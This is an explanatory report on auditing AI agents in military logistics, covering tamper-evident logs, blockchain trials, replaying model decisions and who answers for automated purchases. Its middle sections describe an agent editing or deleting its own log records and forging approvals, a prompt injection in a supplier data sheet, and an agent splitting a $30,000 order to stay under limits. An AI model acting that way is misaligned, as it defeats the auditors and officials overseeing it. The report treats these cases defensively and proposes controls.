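Agent Flight Recorder also made some searches more precise. A text search for policy checks returned 79 events, only one of them relevant, while a search of the recorder's labelled fields returned only that one. However, the researchers wrote the searches themselves and had planted the failures they were looking for. Most of their other tests also used artificial events, and the only real ones were 38 actions by a coding agent. The paper reports no test of the recorder against a system without a blockchain.

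### Who should hold the log?

The clerk's forgery failed only because someone else had kept the code 154. An agency could store copies of such codes with an independent custodian, in a public transparency log or on a blockchain.

| Where the copy is kept | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Independent custodian, such as an inspector general's office | Can hold complete and secret records, and a named official answers for them | Everyone has to trust the custodian, who could lose records or come under pressure |
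| Public transparency log | Outsiders can check that nobody has removed or rewritten entries | The parties must agree on a log, and someone has to watch it |
| Public blockchain | No single organisation controls it, and the parties need not agree on a custodian | It brings fees and outages, and somebody must still store the records themselves |

A custodian is the simplest choice. The agency could send the custodian a root every minute and a full copy of the log every night, to be kept on storage that does not allow overwriting. An outside timestamping service could confirm when each root existed. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes software that combines such timestamps with signatures and a Merkle log to seal the complete record of an agent's session.

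Certificate Transparency, the best-known transparency log, covers the digital certificates that browsers use to identify websites. It works partly because website owners have a reason to check it for certificates they never requested. A supplier might likewise check the entries for its own contracts, but few outsiders would have a reason to monitor transfers between two military depots.

A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers. Lietha (2023) explains in *Blockchain Applications for Federal Government*, a report sponsored by the US Department of Defense, that a majority of these computers must verify each new block of data before it joins the chain. This stops one dishonest participant from rewriting the record. Military proposals usually involve private blockchains, where only approved members run the computers. If one agency runs most of them, the blockchain protects outsiders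 little better than that agency's own database would.

In *Blockchain* (2022), GAO judged the technology "limited or even problematic" for some uses. According to GCN (2022), GAO thought it might suit many participants who do not trust each other but could be too complex for a few who do. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a blockchain themselves, but they think a hash chain on storage that prevents overwriting is enough for internal audits. They also think a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on an auditor.

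A custodian would probably be enough for DLA's purchases, because they already have official auditors. The case for a blockchain is stronger for something like the F-35 parts pool, where several governments and contractors share property and have disagreed about the records. Even there, the partners could appoint a joint custodian if they could agree on one.

### What happened in US military blockchain trials

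In December 2024, the US Army tested a blockchain for tracking equipment bound for Ukraine, from the port of Charleston to its handover in Poland. *75th USARIC Soldier develops a blockchain solution* (An, 2025), an official Army account, calls this the technology's first use in a live Army environment. It says the units involved moved 600 tons of equipment that month, more than in the previous 31 months combined, and presents this as evidence of the system's efficiency. But the team had attached tracking tags to only 10 pieces of equipment, so the blockchain can hardly explain the increase.

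The blockchain trial ran in parallel with the Army's official systems, which limited the damage a fault could do. Breaking Defense's *Blockchain, big data and genAI* (2025) reports that the blockchain stored only encrypted keys to the tracking data, which was kept elsewhere. The next step was to write a requirements document, and officials said that expansion would depend on funding.

Other projects are known mostly from contract awards. Many went to one company, SIMBA Chain, whose technology grew out of a military research project on secure messaging. Blockworks' *US Air Force Pumps $30M Into Blockchain for Supply Chains* reports a $30 million Air Force award, seven earlier Air Force contracts and a $9.5 million Navy contract in 2020. In January 2021, SIMBA Chain announced in *U.S. Navy Awards SIMBA a $1.5 Million SBIR Phase II Contract* that it would build a tool to help DLA gauge demand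 for parts. SiliconANGLE reported that the Navy also started a pilot to track aviation parts through their service lives. The Air Force commissioned a prototype for 3D-printed parts, according to Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business.

Published results are much harder to find. In *Case Study ALAMEDA*, its own account of a Navy depot trial, SIMBA Chain says that its system prevents delays "with adequate data inputs", which many depots would struggle to provide. GAO's *Small Business Administration* found that some federal blockchain efforts had ended and others had not progressed beyond a first pilot. Fox News' *Crypto and the blockchain tech behind it*, an opinion article that urges the military to try again, concedes that earlier pilots had mixed results.

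The Senate Armed Services Committee asked the Department of Defense to brief it by April 1, 2025 on the benefits, risks and current use of blockchain in supply chains. A year after the deadline, GBA's *The Senate, Blockchain and Defense Supply Chains* (2026), a post by a blockchain advocacy group, still asked whether the department had delivered a worthwhile briefing. The trials show that the military can connect a blockchain to a few real shipments, but offer little evidence that the blockchain improved an audit.

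### Why a perfectly sealed log can still be wrong

Cryptography can show that an entry has not changed since someone sealed it, but not that the entry was true. A senior analyst told Breaking Defense that when the Army was tracking aid to Ukraine, its data from Ukrainian forces could arrive as a spreadsheet, a printout of one or a phone call from a liaison officer. If the person taking the call hears 18 instead of 80, the log will preserve the error. Only a count, or a second record from another source, can reveal it.

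Cryptography cannot show that the log contains every event, as Zhao proved for digital signatures. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their recorder's guarantees. An auditor would notice a missing batch because the next batch's root depends on it, but would not notice an individual order that bypassed the recorder. An attacker who takes over the computer can also write new false entries with valid hashes and signatures, although entries covered by an earlier published root remain protected.

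For these reasons, the software being audited should not control its own log. An agent that could edit the log could remove an order and recalculate every later hash, as the clerk did. With access to the signing key, it could forge an approval. If it also decided when to publish the roots, it could wait until it had finished making changes. An agent could do this even without bad intentions. For example, if told to clear up failed tasks, it might delete the records of those failures.

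A safer arrangement puts a gateway between the agent and the purchasing system. The gateway records each order before passing it on, and the purchasing system rejects orders that arrive by any other route. To maintain segregation of duties, the agent has no password for the gateway or the log, and the staff who maintain the agent administer neither.

Someone could still replace the gateway's program with one that skips certain orders. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running it in a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program is running. They leave this to future work and warn that an attacker might steal the key used to produce that proof.

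### Units that lose contact

A unit under fire may lose its connection for days or switch off its radios to avoid being found. Solis (2026) argues in *Predictive Logistics as a Strategic Imperative for Operational Advantage* that a resupply request reveals a unit's intentions and exposes its communications. In his scenario, written as if looking back from 2035, logistics software keeps forecasting without a network by using sensor readings and stored data. The decision record for such a forecast should include the age of the stored data, because an auditor who has current stock figures may otherwise misjudge an order that was sensible given last week's.

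The unit's devices also have to store their own logs. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes a method in which small devices with limited resources build a Merkle tree over their log entries and keep only the root in a separate, trusted place. A supply truck could keep the root on a protected chip or on another vehicle's computer. Since the root is only 32 bytes, the unit could also send it to headquarters in a very short radio message and deliver the full log when it next meets a convoy.

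Timekeeping is harder because many systems set their clocks by satellite, and an enemy can jam or fake the signal. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts about 1.7 seconds a day, or 52 seconds in 30 days. Two such clocks drifting in opposite directions could differ by 104 seconds after a month, enough for a receipt to appear earlier than the handover it confirms. Each entry should therefore include the time of the device's last reliable clock check.

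Hashes can establish the order of some events without a clock. If a truck's entry for a handover contains the hash of a depot's entry, the truck must have made its entry later, because nobody could have known the hash before the depot's entry existed. This does not help with unconnected events, such as deliveries by two trucks that never met.

Hashes can also put limits on when an entry was made. Suppose a unit receives a root that headquarters created at 08:00 on 3 June and includes it in its next entry. That entry cannot have been made earlier. If the unit reconnects at 17:00 on 9 June and sends its own root, all the entries under that root must have existed by then. Between the two times, an auditor has to rely on the unit's own clock, and someone in the unit could backdate an entry by several days.

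Reconnection can also reveal that two programs made incompatible decisions. For example, a forward depot has 40 seals when it loses contact. Software at headquarters, using the last stock report, allocates 30 of them to another unit, while the depot's software issues 25 to local mechanics. Both logs are genuine and both decisions may have followed the rules, but the depot has only 15 seals left to cover the 30 allocated.

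The merging program should keep both logs and add an entry that contains the last hash of each and describes the conflict. Keeping only the later entry would erase one of the decisions. A person can then decide who gets the remaining seals, and an auditor can judge each program by the information it had at the time.

Two logs that split and later rejoin look much like the forks that Agent Flight Recorder treats as tampering. The agency can distinguish these cases by giving every device its own chain from the start. Differences between a depot's chain and headquarters' chain are then expected, but two versions of the same device's chain need an explanation.

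Some devices will never come back. Vehicles can reduce the loss of records by exchanging copies of their logs whenever they meet. If three vehicles hold the same log and each has an independent 20% chance of being destroyed, the chance of losing every copy is 0.8%, but one strike on a convoy could destroy all three. If every copy is lost, a surviving root shows only that the records existed. The agency should record the loss and the last serial number it received, so that auditors know where the gap begins.

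An enemy who captures a working device may also capture its signing key. If the device regularly replaces its key and destroys the previous one, the enemy cannot use the captured key to forge earlier records. Headquarters still has to reject new entries signed with that key and treat any from around the time of capture as doubtful.

### Keeping logs secret without making them useless to auditors

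A supply log can reveal a military plan even if no single entry is sensitive. Orders for cold-weather batteries, blood and extra fuel may each look routine, but if all three are going to the same port, they suggest a force is about to deploy somewhere cold. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) that an adversary could work out something secret by combining pieces of declassified data.

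Bringing records together for an audit creates a similar risk. DLA's Shawn Lennon warned that such data could reach the wrong people (Reece, 2024, *DLA Finance pursues artificial intelligence to pass financial audit*). GAO reduced the risk for its own AI tool by disconnecting it from the internet, but Lennon noted that this also limited what the tool could do. He said DLA would face the same trade-off even with unclassified data.

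Classification limits a record to people with the right clearance and a need to see it. This can protect a shipping schedule well, but fewer auditors can then examine it. If the purchase record is unclassified and the shipping record is secret, the two may also be on separate networks, which makes tracing an order slow manual work. Unnecessary classification makes these problems worse, but too little exposes the shipping plan.

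DefenseScoop reported that an October 2026 memorandum ordered a small trial of an AI-aided classification system at the Department of Defense within six months. If the trial succeeds, the system would become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions. The department hopes to reduce errors and over-classification, but Wallin warned that AI could also misclassify information faster. The system's decisions will need their own records, since a wrong label on a supply log could hide the log from the people who are supposed to check it.

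Selective disclosure lets an auditor read some entries while the rest stay encrypted. In Agent Flight Recorder, a master key produces a key for each batch, and each batch key produces a key for each event in that batch. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys, decrypt those events and use the Merkle tree to confirm that they are the originals. The auditor cannot work out the other keys from these three. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that this depends on a cooperative audit, because anyone who obtains a batch key, for example through a court order, can read the whole batch.

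The method works best when the auditor already knows which events matter. It is much less useful for finding unexpected patterns, such as ten small orders that together exceed a spending limit, because the auditor cannot search or add up encrypted quantities. If the agency chooses which events to reveal, it can withhold the embarrassing ones. The auditor should therefore choose the sample, and the agency should have to explain every key it withholds.

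Even with encryption, Agent Flight Recorder leaves the time of each event and the name of the tool in plain text, and a sudden burst of entries from one depot could reveal that an operation is starting. Publishing one root a minute, however many entries there are, hides such bursts from people outside the agency.

Publishing hashes of individual supply entries would be riskier, because the entries are short and predictable. If there are 1,000 plausible quantities and 500 possible units, an enemy who knows the format can hash all 500,000 combinations in about a second and see which one matches. Adding a long secret random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this, but the agency must keep the number so that auditors can check the hash.

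Giving cleared auditors full access limits auditing the least. They can work inside the agency's secure network, search the complete log and choose their own samples, while the system records what they look at. The public then has to rely on a redacted report, like the PACE audit, in which a pricing percentage is blacked out.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement about data mathematically without revealing the data, might eventually let outsiders check more. For instance, one could show that no order in a sealed log exceeded $25,000. Bindschaedler and colleagues list such proofs as future work. They would suit rules that a computer can test exactly, but an outsider would still need to see the forecast to judge whether 300 seals was a sensible number to buy.

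## Who answers for an action that no person took?

Even a complete and well-protected record has to lead to a person, because nobody can fine or dismiss purchasing software. Supply law divides responsibility among several officials, and a single order for helicopter seals can involve all of them.

### The people who have to answer

In the United States, as the PACE dispute showed, only a contracting officer can make a purchase binding. Under the revised purchasing rules in *FAR Overhaul*, each officer has a written certificate of appointment, usually called a warrant, that states any limits on their authority. Before signing, the officer must check that the contract is lawful and ensure that funds are available. If a rule requires an action without naming who must take it, the contracting officer is responsible. The Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 1* directed defence contracting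 officers to use these rules from February 1, 2026.

A contracting officer can appoint a representative to help monitor a contract. The appointment letter must define the representative's authority and how long it lasts, forbid them to delegate it, and warn that they may be personally liable for unauthorised acts. The rules don't require that warning in the contracting officer's own certificate, though the agency can end the officer's appointment for poor performance.

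The official who certifies a payment faces the most direct financial risk. Under federal law, certifying officials are responsible for the facts and arithmetic on a payment voucher and for the legality of the payment, and they may have to personally repay an improper one. The government can relieve an official who relied on official records and could not reasonably have discovered the error. If software prepares a voucher for 300 seals but the depot received only 298, the official needs to see the receipt as well as the program's total to catch the error.

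When US Army property disappears, an investigator looks for negligence or misconduct that caused the loss. A negligent soldier usually owes no more than one month's basic pay, but a property officer formally accountable for the stock may owe the full value. If a program can change the stock ledger, the property officer needs to know which entries it made.

Commanders must ensure that their units look after military property, though they do not have to approve each transaction. They can assign the work to others, but they remain responsible for it. A commander who lets software release stock overnight must therefore still supervise the arrangement.

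Other countries divide these duties differently. In the United Kingdom, the most senior civil servant at the Ministry of Defence answers personally to Parliament for the ministry's spending. Canada's rules require one person to confirm that goods arrived as agreed and another to authorise payment.

Software cannot hold any of these offices. Under the revised US rules, agencies are to delegate authority for even very small purchases to "individuals" who are federal employees or members of the armed forces. A person therefore has to hold the authority that a purchasing program uses, and the records should identify that person. DLA already records delegations between people. Its *Subpart 1.6* (2022) traces contracting authority from the agency's acquisition director to the heads of five contracting activities, and requires staff to upload written delegations to a document system.

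### How a program gets its own identity

Federal News Network reported that DLA's early bots ran on an employee's Common Access Card, the smart card US defence staff use to log in. A log could therefore show the employee's name on an entry the bot had made.

The unattended bots that followed have their own accounts and digital certificates, electronic files that tie a name to a cryptographic key. FedScoop later reported that 123 of the agency's 136 bots were unattended and that the servers running them had their own credentials. These separate credentials distinguish the bots' work from the employees' work, but if several bots share one server's credentials, an auditor may be able to identify only the server.

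AI agents need a fuller identity record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents obtain permission to act. It recommends recording the particular agent, its operator, the person or process that authorised it, the tools it can use, its limits and how long its authority lasts. When an agent is retired, the operator should cut off its access but keep the identity record, so that auditors can still trace old log entries to the agent.

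The list of tools matters because an agent can gain new powers without any change to its code. For example, an agent that only reads stock levels could start placing orders once someone connects it to the purchasing system. Surapani and colleagues want operators to approve the agent again after such a change. They also warn about "shadow agents", unregistered agents that act through a person's account or a shared password. The purchasing system may then receive only a generic credential, so nobody can trace the order to its source.

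A certificate shows which program sent a request but not whether anyone allowed the program to send it, so the receiving system has to check the program's authority separately.

### Splitting a $30,000 need into four orders

Authority should narrow each time someone passes it on. Surapani and colleagues describe a common failure in which authority widens or loses its connection to the original task. This can easily happen with language models, because people tend to give them goals. A goal such as "Keep the helicopter unit supplied" does not specify what the agent may buy, how much it may spend or whether it may ask another agent to help.

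Suppose a contracting officer authorises Agent A to place orders, and Agent A delegates one job to Agent B. This example assumes the agency may lawfully let software place orders for the officer.

| Term | Officer's authority to Agent A | Agent A's authority to Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $10,000 per order | $10,000 per order |
| Items | Seals and gaskets | One type of hydraulic seal |
| Time | 1–30 June | 9–12 June |
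| Purpose | Restock three depots | Purchase request 204, for 1,200 seals |
| Further delegation | One agent only | None |

The 1,200 seals cost $25 each, or $30,000 in total. Agent B orders 300 seals from each of four suppliers, one order a day for four days. Each order costs $7,500 and complies with every term in the table. Whether the system catches the split depends on what other limits the officer recorded.

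| Additional limit | What happens |
|---|---|
| $10,000 per supplier | All four orders pass |
| $10,000 per day | All four orders pass |
| $10,000 per purchase request | The second order fails because the total reaches $15,000 |
| $10,000 per stock number in 30 days | The second order fails for the same reason |
| $25,000 a month under the officer's authority | The fourth order fails because the total reaches $30,000 |

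The limit on each purchase request works only if every order carries the request number and Agent B cannot create new requests. A limit on each stock number would catch orders placed under several requests, but could miss orders for an interchangeable seal with a different stock number. The monthly limit covers both cases, but it stops the split only after three orders have gone out.

The system should count the monthly total against the officer's authority instead of giving each agent its own allowance. Otherwise, Agent A could divide the job among four agents, each spending only $7,500. The system must also reserve the money before it releases an order, or two orders sent at once could both be approved against the same outdated total. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of many actions among the main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

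An auditor who finds that an order was split still has to find out why. Perhaps no supplier had more than 300 seals, in which case four orders might be sensible, although the officer should still have had a chance to approve the total. Or the agent might have followed a sentence in a supplier's data sheet that read "Split large orders to avoid delays". That would be a prompt injection, in which outside text redirects an agent. The supplier would in effect be using the officer's authority, and an auditor could discover this only if the agency had kept the data sheet.

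Surapani and colleagues recommend treating a model's output as a proposal and checking separately whether the action is permitted. In this example, a gateway outside both agents should keep the running total. The officer could also have prohibited further delegation, as the rules do for human representatives, which would have made Agent B's first order unauthorised whatever its price.

Purchasing law also restricts splitting, but the wording has changed. Part 13 of the codified regulation bars officials from breaking up a need above the micro-purchase threshold, usually $15,000, merely to avoid stricter rules. The corresponding sentence in the revised Part 13 of *FAR Overhaul* mentions only the simplified acquisition threshold, normally $350,000, so on its own it would not cover splitting a $30,000 purchase. An agency that wants its software to stop such splits should therefore write the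 limit into the software's authority, whichever version applies.

### Can one agent check another?

Segregation of duties is harder to apply to agents than to clerks. An agency could have one agent order the seals, another confirm receipt and a third prepare the payment, each with its own account. No single program would control the whole purchase, but if all three used the same model, they might all misread the same confusing invoice.

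Suppose an agent placing orders and an agent checking them each miss 10% of bad orders. Both will miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they use the same model and fail on exactly the same orders, in which case the check catches nothing. The true figure is probably in between, and an agency could estimate it by giving both agents the same set of deliberately faulty orders. Using models from two companies may help, but the models could still share weaknesses if they were trained on similar data.

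An administrator who can edit both agents' instructions could make one agent order unnecessary seals and the other confirm that they arrived, even if the agents have separate accounts. A different person should therefore control each agent's instructions and credentials. Similarly, if the ordering agent creates the agent that approves its orders, the approver's authority ultimately comes from the agent it is supposed to check.

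An auditor can test for this by tracing both agents' authority back to a person. If both chains lead to the same contracting officer, that officer controls two stages that the agency meant to separate. For at least one stage, it would be safer to use a person or a fixed program that compares the order, receipt and invoice. The program cannot judge whether the unit needed 1,200 seals, but the wording of an invoice cannot make it accept quantities of 298 and 300 as a match.

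### What the law says about contracts made by software

The dispute over PACE's signatures involved whether software can form a contract and whether an officer has signed it, two questions that are easy to confuse.

Under the E-SIGN Act, the 2000 electronic-signature law, a contract does not lose its legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it. The agent's action must still be attributable to the person being bound, but the technology company TinyFish points out that the act does not define what makes an action attributable.

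The word "solely" limits how much this helps an agency. A supplier or auditor cannot reject a contract just because a computer made it, but can still argue that nobody with authority approved it.

Some state laws are more explicit. The West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, part of the state's version of a uniform act, allows electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. This provision is not a federal purchasing rule and does not give a program the authority of a US contracting officer.

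The law on signatures is closer to the inspector general's view that a person must intend to sign. The E-SIGN Act's definition of an electronic signature, reproduced by OpenJurist, includes that intent. The purchasing regulation requires a symbol that is affixed with an individual's knowledge and consent and shows a "present intention to authenticate the writing".

In 2003, the councils responsible for the regulation declined to replace its definition of a signature with the one in the E-SIGN Act, arguing that the act's definition did not reflect an intention to authenticate (*Federal Acquisition Regulation; Electronic Signatures*, Federal Register, 2003). This seems a harsh reading, since the act does require intent. But the decision shows that the councils considered intent important and did not want electronic purchasing to weaken it.

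The 2003 notice partly supports DLA's argument from standing consent, because it cites an older decision that a person may adopt any symbol as a signature. But the same decision requires the person to know that the symbol is being affixed, and the word "present" fits poorly with consent given months earlier for an order nobody had yet requested. The inspector general therefore has the better argument about the signature, even if DLA was right that PACE was an electronic agent.

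Current rules do not clearly resolve the dispute. In the codified text as of June 2026, the eCFR's *Contracting officer's signature* allows only contracting officers to sign contracts for the United States. The revised Part 4 of *FAR Overhaul* keeps this requirement and accepts a digital signature made with the certificate on the officer's own identity card. A program that signs with its own certificate does not fit that description. If it uses the officer's certificate, an outsider may think the officer signed personally. The rule does not state whether an officer can authorise such signatures in advance.

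At least one part of the Department of Defense has made an exception. *Subpart 5804.1* of the Defense Information Systems Agency's purchasing rules treats certain automatic contract changes as "binding and legal" when they carry a computer-generated signature block. This exception is weak support for fully automated awards. The changes only adjust existing telecommunications contracts for usage charges, so software does not choose a supplier, and an agency's own rules generally may not conflict with the main regulation.

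The text of the department's purchasing rules may change again. Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* describes the department's changes as technically temporary exceptions that it has not yet added to the codified text. An auditor reviewing a 2026 purchase will need to know which version applied on the day of the purchase.

Under US rules, an agency may be able to ratify, or approve afterwards, a purchase in which an AI agent exceeded its authority. The government must have accepted the goods or otherwise benefited, the price must be fair, funds must have been available at the time of the order, and the contract must have been proper apart from the missing authority. The rules were written for a "Government representative" who lacked authority, and it is unclear whether a program counts as one. Until someone settles this, a supplier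 that fills an agent's unauthorised order risks not being paid.

### Is the named person really responsible?

Some people would say naming a responsible official solves the problem. The official can refuse to authorise a program, set its limits, check samples of its work and switch it off. People have little reason to do these things carefully if nobody faces consequences for a bad program. Commanders already answer for units without being able to watch everything they do, so an official can be responsible for a program without personally approving each transaction.

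Others argue that the official is there mainly to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because a human absorbs responsibility for the failure of an automated system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A contracting officer who cannot see the orders, change the model or stop the program would fit this description.

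Requiring the officer to approve every order might only disguise the problem. Approving DLA's roughly 10,000 automated orders a day would take about 21 people working eight-hour days if they spent one minute on each, which is hardly enough time to check that an order meets every legal requirement. At 15 minutes each, it would take more than 310 people and remove much of the benefit of automation.

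In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) argue that the military should not give AI agents the leading role in command. They say that command depends on predictability and accountability, but a system may do something nobody anticipated and so exceed its commander's intent, which they call "insubordination by algorithm". They think that explaining which data influenced the system would not be enough, because it would not morally justify the action. They want AI to support human judgement within clear limits.

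The argument mainly concerns the use of force, although autonomous logistics chains are listed among the systems that widen AI's effects. It is much weaker for routine purchases. Ordering a seal at the usual price seldom needs a moral justification, but deciding which of two units under fire gets the last 15 seals might. "Insubordination" is also a misleading word for software, which has no duty to obey. If an agent splits an order because its limits allowed it to, it is better to start an investigation with the people who set those limits.

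Responsibility for the $30,000 split depends on the details. If the officer knew that the limit applied only to single orders and chose not to add a limit on the total, the officer should answer for that choice. If the officer set a total limit but the program's operator failed to enforce it, most of the responsibility lies with the operator. If the agency gave the officer a standard form that had no space for a total limit and that the officer could not change, holding the officer solely responsible would be unfair. An auditor therefore needs records of what the official knew, which settings they could change, what warnings they received and whether they could stop the program.

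US payment law offers a possible compromise. Agencies may check smaller payment vouchers by statistical sample. A certifying official who follows the approved procedure in good faith is not liable for errors in the unsampled vouchers, as long as the agency tries to recover the money. A similar rule could make contracting officers responsible for a program's limits and for reviewing samples of its orders, while the agency bears the cost of errors that a proper review would have missed.

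## Can a model's decision be replayed and explained afterwards?

To judge whether a proper review would have caught an error, an auditor has to find out how the software came to make it. The auditor can replay the decision, by running the same software on the recorded inputs to see whether it decides the same way, and can look for an explanation of why those inputs led to that output. Both are straightforward when software follows a few fixed rules. They are harder when it has learned from data, and hardest with a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and most AI agents, which may give different answers to the same question.

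### Rules, forecasts and language models

The inventory program from the earlier example will decide to buy every time an auditor replays it with 430 seals and a reorder point of 497. If a replay gives a different answer, someone may have altered the record, the agency may have kept the wrong version of the program, or the program may have used something that nobody recorded, such as the time of day.

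A trained forecasting model can usually be replayed just as well, because the numbers it learned stay fixed once training ends. *Transforming defense logistics planning* (Bella, 2026) describes a random forest that DLA has used to estimate how long suppliers take to deliver. A random forest trains many decision trees on different random samples of past data and averages their estimates. DLA's model analysed ten years of purchasing history, and in March 2025 DLA changed 165,000 lead times on its recommendation.

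To replay one of these estimates, an auditor needs the original trained model and the data and settings used at the time. Training a new forest on the same history could give a different estimate, because the random samples may differ. Even a small difference, such as 96 days for the seals instead of 90, could trigger a purchase. DLA's planners also made exceptions to the model's recommendations, so a replay could show what the model recommended for a part but not which lead time DLA entered.

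### Why a language model's answer varies

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token. At higher settings, an agent given identical inputs may choose Supplier A on Monday and Supplier B on Tuesday.

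A temperature of zero does not remove all the variation, because the probabilities can still shift slightly. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of addition matters. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model does an enormous number of additions for each token, and a tiny difference can decide which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks.

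The order of addition depends largely on batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how its chips divide up the arithmetic. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a research article from an AI company, identifies this as the main reason language model services give varying answers at a temperature of zero. An agency's answer about seals may depend on how busy the vendor's server was, which the agency normally cannot see or record.

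The company's researchers sent a large open model the same request 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, asking about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the researchers fixed the order of the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were the same.

Vendors are another source of variation. *NovaFabric* lists model weights, the numbers a model has learned, among the parts of an agent that can change without notice. A vendor can also withdraw a version, so that customers can no longer rerun it. An agency that runs an open model on its own computers can keep the exact version, but for a hosted model it would need a contract requiring the vendor to preserve old versions or at least announce changes.

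The agency's own records of its settings can also be wrong. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) compared repeated runs of AI agents on invented financial tasks. For the Claude models, the logs showed a temperature of zero, but the software had never sent that setting to the vendor. An auditor who relied on those logs would have replayed the decisions under the wrong conditions.

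### What repeatable answers cost

Thinking Machines' remedy makes the chip add numbers in the same order however many requests it is handling. In a test with a smaller model, the time to produce 1,000 answers rose from 26 seconds to 55, and fell to 42 after some tuning. Other researchers have since measured the slowdown on different systems. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that the approach reduced output by 24% to 36% across a range of workloads. In one case, only one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, but the slower mode applied to all of them, and total output fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of up to 74%. At that level, the same work would need nearly four times as many machines.

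Both groups built faster methods. LLM-42 generates text at full speed, rechecks it in blocks of a fixed size and rewrites anything that does not match. In the case with 11 requests, it produced 911 tokens a second. CoRun processes each prompt by itself, then pads every batch with dummy entries to keep the batch size constant while the model writes. It produced 15% to 324% more output than the fixed-order method.

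A supply agency could probably accept this, especially if it used the repeatable mode only for requests that might lead to an order. It is less clear how much the mode would help an audit years later, because CoRun's guarantee applies only if the model, hardware, software and settings all stay the same. *DiFR* (2025) notes that an auditor can check for an exact match on a fixed system, but that real services often mix several types of chip. According to *Vosti* (2026), the software that schedules requests and manages the server's memory must also be repeatable. To replay a 2026 order in 2031, an agency might have to keep a 2026 server working.

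The agency must also have used the repeatable mode when the agent made the original decision. An auditor who switches it on later will get the same answer every time, but it may not be the answer the agent gave.

### Stored answers and live reruns

An agency can avoid some of these difficulties by storing the model's responses and reusing them in the replay. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that files each response under a hash of the complete request, including the messages, the model's identifier and the definitions of its tools. When the same request comes up during a replay, the software supplies the stored response. In its strict mode, the replay fails if a step depended on something unrepeatable, such as reading the clock, and the software reports which step.

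This kind of replay tests everything around the model. It can show that the ordering software correctly turned the response "buy 300 seals" into an order for 300 seals. It can't show whether the model would give that response again, because the replay doesn't run the model.

A replay needs stored responses from the agent's tools as well as from the model. When *NovaFabric*'s developer tested replay with stored model responses, the software made no calls to a live model in any of ten scenarios. But only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to completion, because the software could not yet replace the tools with stored responses.

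To learn how the model behaves, an auditor has to run it again. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent queries its tools as they are now, from a replay with frozen data. A live rerun of the seal purchase would use today's stock figures, so a different result might be reasonable. Frozen data avoids this problem, but the agent may request something it did not request the first time, such as the stock at a third depot, and the auditor has to decide in advance what the replay should return.

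Agents often reach the same decision by different routes. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 invented financial cases in July 2026, running each model three times on every case. The table shows the average share of runs that matched the most common result for their case.

| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
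| Names and order of the tools used | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, plus what the agent asked and received | 51.5% | 45.0% |

In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and always passed the problem to a person. But in one run it worded a search differently and found no history, while in the other two it found an entry covering 50 earlier cases. An auditor who compared only the decisions would have missed this difference. Similarly, a purchasing agent might check a supplier's record in some runs but not in others.

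Matching replays do not show that the records are complete either. In a separate test, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from each of 48 run records. The repeated runs still matched perfectly, because they were all missing the same call. Comparing the altered records with a second record of completed calls revealed all 48 gaps.

### What 90 matching runs out of 100 would show

Suppose an agent bought seals from Supplier A, and an auditor replays the decision 100 times with frozen data. The agent picks Supplier A in 90 runs. Its underlying rate, the share it would reach over a very large number of runs, may be a little higher or lower than 90%. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval for that rate:

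(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p = 0.9 is the observed share, n = 100 is the number of runs, and z = 1.96 is the value for a 95% interval. The result is 0.8852 ± 0.0596, or about 83% to 94%. With only a few runs, the interval would be much wider, so an auditor could learn little from them.

| Runs that matched | 95% interval for the underlying rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 44% to 100% |
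| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 100 of 100 | 96% to 100% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 4% |

Khatchadourian makes the same point another way. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and a second answer otherwise, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs only 43%. A vendor that advertises perfect agreement should therefore state how many runs it compared.

The 90 matches suggest that Supplier A was a typical choice for this agent with these inputs. The variation in the other ten runs may be harmless if the agent chose other approved suppliers at nearly the same price. But if it chose a barred supplier even once, the auditor has found a weakness that the original order did not reveal.

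The interval does not give the probability that the order was correct. The agent might choose an overpriced supplier 90 times because it misreads a quotation the same way each time. The interval also does not establish that the record is genuine, since a forger would probably record the choice the agent was most likely to make.

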